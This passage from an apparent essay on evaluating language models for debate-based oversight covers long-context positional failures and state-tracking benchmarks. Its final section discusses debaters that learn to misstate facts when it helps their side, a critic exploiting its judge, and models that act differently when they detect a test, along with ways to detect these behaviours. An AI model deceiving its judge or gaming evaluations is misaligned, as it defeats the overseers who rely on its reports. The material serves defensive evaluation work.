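The dip in the middle is easy to miss because standard tests seldom check for it. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audited 11 long-context benchmarks. Two, both mainly about retrieving facts, systematically varied the target's position, three controlled it only partly, and six did not control it at all. None varied position, surrounding text and length together for reasoning tasks. The researchers also checked the main results tables for four leading Chinese models as of May 2026 and found no scores on any of seven established families of long-context tests.

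Their own experiment put a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long input. The rest of the input was other problems with worked solutions, problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. They tested nine models, with 50 trials per condition. The most striking result came from Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash when the surrounding text was problems with worked solutions.

| Length of input | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle |
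|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 96% | 84% |
| 32,000 tokens | 98% | 74% |
| 64,000 tokens | 96% | 8% |

A test that always put the problem at the end would have missed this failure. Length and position alone do not explain it, since the same model solved every problem placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose. The five models in the first round apparently often solved the wrong problem. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

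Newer models did better when the problem was placed among worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, three of the four stayed within 6 percentage points of their accuracy with the problem at the end, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 100% to 68%. But among unsolved problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the length. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this drop may have occurred because similar questions distracted the models, rather than because of position itself.

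The distinction may matter little for a debate, because a transcript surrounds each entry with hundreds of similar ones. A more important difference is that this experiment put the question in the middle of the input. A debater usually gets the question last and has to find an entry in the middle, which may be easier. The designer should test that arrangement directly, starting with step 512, the first midpoint.

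Models can also have weak spots at the start or end of an input. In one of Lee's tests, a small model misread the first event in the same way in 21 of 23 inputs. Putting three dummy events before it removed the problem. Another model's errors were concentrated near the end of its input, and adding training examples from late positions cut the errors there from 30 to 2.

### From room swaps to ordinary language

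Passing a test on room swaps shows that a model can follow events in one fixed format. Evidence is mixed on whether this ability carries over to other records.

Yen and colleagues compared the scores of 23 models on 12 tasks. One was a game with 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, in which the model had to follow swaps and give the final positions of the balls on one table. Scores on this game correlated only weakly with scores on any other task, including one in which models had to reproduce lines of real code after a series of changes. Scores on most of the other state-tracking tasks correlated fairly strongly with one another. The weak correlation may partly reflect floor effects, since many models did no better than guessing on the cup game. Even so, a model's score on following swaps may be a poor guide to how well it follows changes to code.

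In Lee's tests, GPT-6.1 Terra correctly extracted every swap from documents of 1,000 lines, but it identified the recorded change in free-form comments from software projects only 9.6% of the time. Terra had not been trained on such records and probably did not know which values were common. But wording also mattered for the smaller model that had been trained on them, which was right on 92% of comments that stated the change explicitly, far more often than on the free-form ones.

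Models do better on short stories. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote stories of a few sentences in which someone tidies a room and moves objects between containers. People had up to 40 seconds to read each story. When they had to recall where an object ended up, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on stories with three objects. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost always right.

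The researchers also varied which object they asked about, to check whether people just remembered the latest one. In another test, they replaced familiar objects with invented words such as "pothlard", which changed the models' accuracy by no more than 3 points. The stories name each object and its new place whenever it moves, so the latest sentence about an object is often enough to answer. Tracking an object in these stories is therefore more like overwriting a variable than swapping rooms. The stories are also far shorter than the transcripts in a debate.

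A model can also pass simple tests in English with a faulty method. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a standard test in which objects are put into and taken out of numbered boxes. They found that the models did not keep track of the boxes' contents as they read. When an instruction removed an object from a box, the models suppressed that object's name whichever box the question was about. This still gives the right answer if each object exists only once and is never put back after being removed, as in the standard test.

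Tang and colleagues therefore added three situations where the shortcut fails. The table shows the share of cases where each model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
| An object leaves one box and later goes into another | 62% | 1% |

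Both models are old, and the first situation is odd enough that a reader might also suspect a mistake in the text. The method is still worth copying. A designer testing room swaps could include pairs of events that cancel each other out, states that recur, and people who never move.

Several resources can help a designer move from swaps to ordinary language in stages. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) expresses the transitions of a small state machine as English sentences of varying length, so a program can still compute the correct state. If accuracy drops at this stage, the model has trouble reading the events. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) replaces the names of states with random characters, using a new set for each test case, to rule out reliance on familiar wording.

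*Grid-Bench* (2026) lists three datasets of real texts with annotated states: ProPara, which records where things are as a process unfolds; OpenPI, which covers a wider range of properties; and TRIP, which consists of short stories about physical events. Software histories are another source, since a repository stores every intermediate version. One LEAPS task switches two consecutive changes in such a history and has the model find the pair, which is close to an error-location query.

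The last stage tests the model on a sample of the scheme's own transcripts, with states that people have checked by hand. Few projects could check 590 of these for each condition. If the model made no errors on a hundred, that would only show that its error rate is below 3%. At a 3% error rate, 74% of ten-query debates would be free of errors.

### When the model gains from a wrong answer

None of these tests rewarded a model for winning an argument, and no published experiment seems to have compared a model's answers to step queries before and after debate training. Training could make the model better at looking up steps, since accurate answers help an honest debater win. It could also teach the model to misstate a step when this helps its side, much as the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to exploit its judge. The designer should therefore repeat the test on the trained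 debater, using a real debate prompt.

To tell honest mistakes from lies, the designer can ask the same question about the same transcript twice, changing only the side the model has to defend, so that the true state helps its case in one version and hurts it in the other. Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both. If a debater makes 3 errors in 590 trials when the truth helps and 40 when it hurts, inability is an unlikely explanation. The designer can also compare the debater's answers with those of an isolated copy that has no side to defend.

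Debate is designed to allow for some debaters lying, so a biased A does not by itself make the scheme unusable. The designer still has to establish that an honest A could have given the right answer and that B catches the false one. A program can test B by playing A's part with a planted error and counting how often B picks the correct half. The test should also include cases where A's claim is true, because otherwise a B that objects to everything would look reliable.

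A model may behave differently if it can tell a test from a real debate. Once the system is in use, the designer can make tests harder to detect by mixing transcripts with known states into the real debates, in the same format. These transcripts would also show whether a later update to the model has changed its error rate.
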